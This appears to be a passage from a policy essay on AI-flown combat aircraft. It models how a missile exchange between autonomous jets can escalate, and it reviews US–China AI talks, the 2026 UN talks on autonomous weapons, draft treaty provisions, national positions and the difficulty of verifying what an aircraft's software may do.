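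One of B's jets turns towards A's patrol to identify it and locks its radar on to the leading jet to get a better track. Three seconds after the lock, A's leading jet fires. B's jets detect the launch and lock on to A's second jet as well so that they can fire at both. At six seconds they fire one missile at each, and A's second jet fires back at nine seconds. Four missiles are in the air, and the first will arrive in under a minute. The operations centres notice after a few minutes that they have lost aircraft, and the two defence ministers hear after a quarter of an hour.

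Both ministers receive accurate reports. A's minister learns that B's aircraft approached, locked on and fired two missiles, while B's minister learns that A shot first at an aircraft that was only observing. Neither can easily tell whether anyone on the other side ordered the attack. Better target recognition would not have helped, because every jet identified its opponent correctly and followed its orders. The Patriot failures in Iraq, by contrast, began with a wrong classification.

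Whether such an exchange grows depends on both sides' rules. Let a be the average number of shots A's jets fire for each shot from B, and b the number B's jets fire for each shot from A. After one reply from each side, the number of shots has changed by a factor of

a × b

In the example, B fires two missiles in reply to one, so b is 2, and A fires one in reply to two, so a is 0.5. The product is 1, so the exchange would continue at about the same rate until jets or missiles ran out. If B allowed only one missile in reply, the product would be 0.5 and the exchange would tend to die out. One country can therefore make a runaway battle less likely without the other's agreement, but it has to accept the military disadvantage alone.

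| Limit set before the flight | How it breaks the sequence | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only a missile launch counts as an attack, not a radar lock | A's leading jet does not fire | The enemy can shoot first, so A may lose a jet |
| Stay 100 kilometres away from the other side's patrols | The jets never come within range of A's rule | The jet must give way whenever the enemy moves forward |
| Answer a missile with one missile, only at the jet that launched it | B leaves A's second jet alone, so that jet has no reason to fire | A's second jet survives and can attack later |
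| After any shot, turn away and hold fire until an officer renews permission | B's jets do not shoot back | The enemy can clear the area by firing one missile |
| A person must approve any shot at another country's aircraft | A's leading jet has to wait for an officer | A jammed link leaves the jet unable to fight |

These limits would add to the area and shot limits that a directive already contains. Refusing to treat a radar lock as an attack seems to offer the best trade-off for an uncrewed patrol. Few commanders would want to tell a pilot to wait until someone had fired at him, but an uncrewed jet can take that risk as long as the country can accept losing it and nobody is relying on it for protection.

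### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, found that leaders may be willing to accept the loss of a drone. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he studied how remotely piloted aircraft affect a crisis by running nearly identical games at the same time. Every group faced the same shootdown, but he told some that the lost aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone, as he explains in *War on the Rocks*. The groups that lost a drone escalated less.

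Comparing groups this way gives better evidence about cause than a single game does, because the rest of the crisis stays the same. A real incident also fits the result. On 20 June 2019, during a period of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says a wider war did not follow because the aircraft was a drone. That may be right, but one incident cannot show what the United States would have done if Iran had killed a pilot.

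Despite this result, drones may still not make the world more peaceful overall. In an earlier abstract, Lin-Greenberg argues that countries use force more often when they can send drones instead of people, even though each crisis is less likely to escalate. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft has a 20 percent chance of leading to a serious conflict, and losing a drone has a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one serious conflict in a year would be 36 percent with two crewed losses and about 40 percent with ten drone losses, because the larger number of losses would outweigh the lower risk from each.

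Lin-Greenberg's findings and RAND's can both be true because they concern different moments. His players decided what to do after learning they had lost an aircraft. In the sequence over the islands, the software has fired all four missiles before any leader can show restraint. If all four jets are uncrewed and the shooting stops there, his results suggest the ministers may well let the matter drop. That would be much harder if a missile had hit a crewed aircraft or the jets had gone on to attack a ship.

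In RAND's wargame, China attacked a cargo ship and aircraft that had no one aboard, and Japan and the United States responded by killing the crew of a Chinese submarine. China's attacks were more provocative than a single shootdown because they continued over several moves and threatened Japan's trade. China also had people aboard the vessel that the allies most wanted to stop. A country that loses only machines can still end up killing people if its opponent has automated less.

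### Rules for encounters between autonomous systems

Countries can also try to prevent such encounters by agreement. In a 2021 paper for CNAS, an American research institute, Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and the analyst Paul Scharre proposed ways to do this, including an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop their ships and aircraft from provoking each other by accident. The new agreement would set similar rules for autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea. It would also make it clearer how far a person had intended a machine's actions, which the two ministers in the example cannot tell.

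Horowitz and Scharre also emphasised testing, since a country that tests its systems properly is less likely to surprise its neighbours. In his 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz again argues for an incidents agreement, and adds dialogue between governments and possibly rules on human involvement in early-warning systems.

An incidents agreement would be easier to monitor than a ban on autonomous weapons. Both sides can detect how close a jet came and whether it locked on with its radar, but nobody can tell from outside whether it needs permission to fire. An agreement that prohibited radar locks and set a minimum distance would have prevented the battle over the islands if both countries had put the rules into their software.

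Existing rules do not fit uncrewed craft well. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, argues that some rules require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping lookouts on duty, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), he proposes that the United States and China amend their existing agreements.

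### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China made some progress on AI in 2026 but did not publicly agree on any rules for autonomous aircraft. After Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington in September, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China said in its statement that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that none of this included a means of enforcement or verification.

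The channel seems to be mainly for other kinds of accident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The governments would still have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up the channel and also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

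Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's official account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

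Bessent also gave a broader version, in which humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The battle over the islands would not break the narrower promise, because a routine patrol is not a major military operation and a person sends out the AI-flown jets anyway. The broader promise might require a person to approve each shot, or only to sign the orders beforehand.

The talks most relevant to such a patrol received much less attention. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed their existing rules for encounters in the air and at sea. These talks would be a natural place to add the amendments Shugart wants, but the Chinese defence ministry's statement did not mention uncrewed aircraft. Earlier that month, another group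 met in Washington to discuss crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two governments are preparing a memorandum on the subject, and that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

A hotline could help only after the missiles had been fired over the islands. B's minister could explain that his jet had only been trying to identify A's patrol, and both sides could order their remaining aircraft home before either government chose a response. This depends on both sides keeping the line open when relations are at their worst. In August 2022 China suspended its hotline with the United States after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023.

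## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Any agreement between the United States and China about crises would bind only those two countries. The main worldwide talks on autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 its 128 member countries agreed to spend two more years drafting rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

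### A forum that works by consensus

The 1980 Convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

A review conference meets every five years to decide what to do next. The fifth conference, in 2016, set up a group of governmental experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons. The group's later mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding document, so the group could work on the content before deciding whether it would be binding.

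The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. This rule encourages the military powers, the countries most likely to build AI-flown fighters, to take part, because nobody can outvote them. But any deal is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, according to an AP report in Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Frustrated governments have previously concluded bans outside the Convention, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

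### What the Review Conference decided

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting. The group recommended that the conference endorse its set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

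Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Delegates met all night but could not overcome Russia's objections. Shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

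A group of governmental experts now has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Thöni said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that countries would decide at the end of the process whether the instrument would be binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding agreement was still possible.

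The mandate does move the talks forward, because the group previously had to produce only elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. But any country that opposed a treaty in November can oppose one again in 2028. In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), the German Bundestag's research service had already judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition.

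### Which weapons the text covers

The final report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator.

On 4 September, In den Bosch read an explanation into the record, which is preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that what matters is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. He also distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have selected and a class of targets, such as enemy fighters, within which the software chooses. The text covers weapons that choose within a class.

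Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction but gives more weight to intended use, so an aircraft could be semi-autonomous under the Directive yet autonomous under the UN text. It is unclear whether an aircraft is "capable" of something it could do only after a software update. If so, the UN text might cover nearly every modern combat drone with good sensors. If not, an air force could move its aircraft in and out of the text's scope by changing a software file.

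The new wording describes the components as "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the change could bring in sensors and analysis programs that only sometimes feed information to a weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. The difference hardly matters for a platform-integrated aircraft, which has everything in one airframe. But if a Ghost Bat fired automatically using a Super Hornet's target data, the Super Hornet's radar might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need its own legal review.

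### Bans and rules

The talks, held by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), follow a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, shows how this would work. Negotiators weakened the draft before they adopted the final report.

The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. It also prohibits using one to attack civilians deliberately, or using one whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. These bans largely restate existing law. The last is the most relevant to AI-flown aircraft, because whether it applies depends on where and how a commander uses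 the weapon.

For other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
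- Make sure people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" give it a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Under the draft, states should also conduct legal reviews and realistic tests, train operators and guard against automation bias. If a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, they should review the weapon again. The draft sets no maximum duration, area or number of attacks.

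Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported passages. Several provisions were removed in September, and the final report omits references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment.

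In den Bosch also deleted the December draft's paragraph on manufacturing, under which states were not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the text mainly covers how countries use these weapons and is much weaker on whether they may build or sell them.

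### One aircraft over the sea and over towns

Suppose an air force prepares one type of platform-integrated aircraft in two ways. The closed-zone version may attack only military aircraft, must stay within airspace over the sea that the government has closed to civilian traffic, and may fire at most four missiles. The ground-attack version may attack any vehicle or building that its software classifies as military, along a front line that runs through several towns. It has no fixed boundary and may attack until it runs out of weapons. A commander can recall either version while the link works, and a timer locks its weapons after two hours.

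| Provision in the December draft | Closed-zone version | Ground-attack version |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation as an autonomous weapon | Covered | Covered |
| Ban on inherently unlawful weapons | Probably not banned | Probably not banned, since the same aircraft could fight lawfully elsewhere |
| Ban where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Probably complies, if tests support its identification of aircraft and the zone is really clear | Probably fails |
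| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Meets all four | Has a time limit and a very broad target limit, but no area limit or cap on attacks |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Meets it | Fails for lack of a perimeter |
| Deactivation | Meets it | Meets it |
| Human legal assessment | A commander can make it before the flight | Doubtful, because conditions differ at each target |

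The ground-attack version fails mainly because its commander cannot know who will be near each target when the aircraft attacks. Tests might give him a good estimate of the total harm, perhaps two civilian deaths in 20 attacks, but the draft does not specify whether such an average would count as "anticipating" the effects. The average shouldn't count, because proportionality applies to each attack, and 19 harmless attacks cannot make up for one on a minor target beside a full school.

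The commander could nominally fix some of the failures by drawing a boundary 200 kilometres across and limiting the aircraft to eight attacks, which might be all it has weapons for. The aircraft would then have a limit under every heading, but the people in the towns would be hardly any safer. A strict reviewer would still reject the plan, because the limits are supposed to make the effects foreseeable and controllable. A more lenient reviewer could approve it, and the draft gives no figure that would settle the disagreement.

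Because of the "and/or" in the deactivation clause, a self-deactivation mechanism is enough to satisfy it. An aircraft with the timer could therefore fight alone for two hours, over the sea or over a town, without breaking the clause, even if the link had failed and no person could intervene. The requirement for a human to assess the legal obligations does not rule this out, because the draft does not specify when the assessment must take place.

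The term "military objects" is also unclear. Soldiers are lawful targets but not objects, so on a literal reading the ground-attack version could destroy an empty truck but not attack the platoon beside it. Negotiators may not have intended this, since no provision expressly bans attacks on combatants. The closed-zone version would attack crewed aircraft, which are objects with people inside. The Red Cross wants a clear ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, but even that might not settle whether such weapons could attack a crewed fighter.

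### The countries that oppose a treaty

At the preparatory meeting, Russia argued that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. Russia also wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion and opposed taking the subject to another forum.

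The example of the two aircraft partly supports Russia's position, because existing law already gives strong grounds for rejecting the ground-attack version. But it shows that two governments could apply the same law to the same aircraft and disagree. Russia's claim about reducing harm might be true of some weapons, but there is little public evidence from combat to test it.

The United States also opposed binding rules in November. AP reports that the United States, like Russia, wants fewer limits on developing such weapons. It prefers the Directive's flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which summarises a Reuters report, also lists Israel as an opponent.

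Türkiye, where Baykar builds the Kızılelma, accepted the September report with reservations. It said that references to control and human judgment should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for binding rules. Both positions would leave Baykar free to pursue its plan for autonomous patrols.

### China, India and France

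China's position is less clear. At the preparatory meeting it welcomed the group's report and supported the "continuous development of rules" within the Convention, but did not commit to a treaty. It also wanted any new mandate to be acceptable to everyone. This wording lets China support regulation in general while keeping the ability to block a rule it dislikes.

India chaired the first expert group in 2017. *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urges the Indian government to work with like-minded countries on a consensus-based framework. It cites India's experience after its 1974 nuclear test, when other countries created the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports, as a reason for countries to agree on restraint before the consequences become irreversible. The article is evidence of the debate in India, but not a statement of the government's position.

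France falls between the opponents of binding rules and their strongest supporters. Rabechault and Zamora report in *'A moral red line'?* that France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones if a commander has "appropriate control". A French admiral told them that the form of control varies with the system and the situation. In practice, this could bring France's position on a particular aircraft fairly close to the American one, even though France describes its policy as a ban.

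### The case for a treaty and the Assembly vote

The seven countries that proposed negotiations argue that weapons are developing faster than diplomacy. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also argued that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the disputes that remained in the group's last week.

The Red Cross's main argument is that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. It therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of the others. The closed-zone aircraft could probably meet these restrictions if its attacks on crewed aircraft did not count as targeting people.

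Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch call for negotiations limited to one year. They fear unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability, and want rules before the weapons become established in military practice. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. A treaty would not bind criminals, but controls on manufacture and transfer could make the weapons harder for them to get. This is one reason to regret the deletion of the paragraph in September.

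Some analysts think the talks leave out the more urgent problem. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told Rabechault and Zamora that the agenda was "very narrow" because it omitted AI that finds targets for people to approve. He pointed to the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day. The UN text does not cover a weapon if a person approves each target, but someone who approves one every few seconds may exercise less judgment than the commander who prepared the closed-zone patrol.

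The number of countries that support a treaty depends on what they have to commit to. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including a majority of the Convention's members (70 of 128). Reuters counted around 100 countries in favour of binding rules at the November conference.

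The largest count of supporting states comes from the UN General Assembly, where countries vote and none has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to the Red Cross. The committee's 2025 resolution received 156 votes. The full Assembly normally votes on such resolutions after the committee does. It adopted the 2025 text as resolution 80/57, which asked the Convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Red Cross describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

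These resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without committing itself to anything. Still, they show that many countries might join a treaty outside the Convention. Such a treaty could set stricter limits, but it would probably not include the United States and Russia, which are more likely to produce AI-flown fighters than most of the countries that would sign.

### Checking what an aircraft's software may do

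Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify even if every country signed it. An aircraft that needs permission for each shot looks the same as one that does not, and an air force could switch between the two by loading different software. Watching an attack would rarely help, because an observer cannot see whether a person approved it.

The December draft does not provide for inspections. Each country would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. Countries could voluntarily exchange information about how they conduct legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A government can explain its procedures without revealing how its aircraft identify targets, which makes such exchanges easy to accept but also means they cannot prove that a particular aircraft follows those procedures.

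Inspecting the software would provide stronger evidence. Inspectors could examine an approved version and calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. They could later check whether an aircraft carried the same version. But they would need access to some of an air force's most valuable secrets, and Türkiye has put on record that nothing in the group's report should require it to share source code or training data. Even with access, inspectors might not be able to read a neural network's code and predict what it would do. Their findings would also be valid only until the next software update, and the U.S. Air Force hopes to deliver updates overnight.

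Alternatively, each aircraft could keep a sealed record of what its sensors detected, what it attacked and when a person gave permission. After each flight, the country would send the record's fingerprint to an international body but keep the record itself secret. If somebody alleged an unlawful attack, the country would open the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it since. This would protect secrets better than routine inspections would. However, a country could withhold the fingerprint, lose the aircraft or falsify the record before sealing it. Even an accurate record could show that an officer pressed a button but not that he considered the target, and it would help only after the attack.

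Limits on area and time are easier to monitor. If a government announced a closed zone and its hours, other countries could use radar to detect an aircraft that kept fighting outside them. Horowitz and Scharre's proposed rules for encounters have the same advantage. But an enemy can learn where to find a patrol from its announcement, and other countries cannot determine by radar whether the software chose the targets inside the zone.

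Inspectors could also look for the equipment an aircraft needs to find targets on its own, such as a fire-control radar. But a human-controlled drone may carry the same sensors, so banning those sensors would also ban aircraft that most treaty supporters would accept.

A treaty can still influence countries without inspections. The Convention's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system either, but military lawyers can apply its rules when they review a new weapon. Clear limits would give those lawyers firmer grounds to reject the ground-attack aircraft, and would give investigators a standard to apply after a disputed strike. However, an air force could secretly break the rules much more easily with an AI-flown fighter than with a banned laser, because it would not need to build or hide a new weapon. It could follow the treaty in peacetime and remove the need for human permission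 on the first day of a war.
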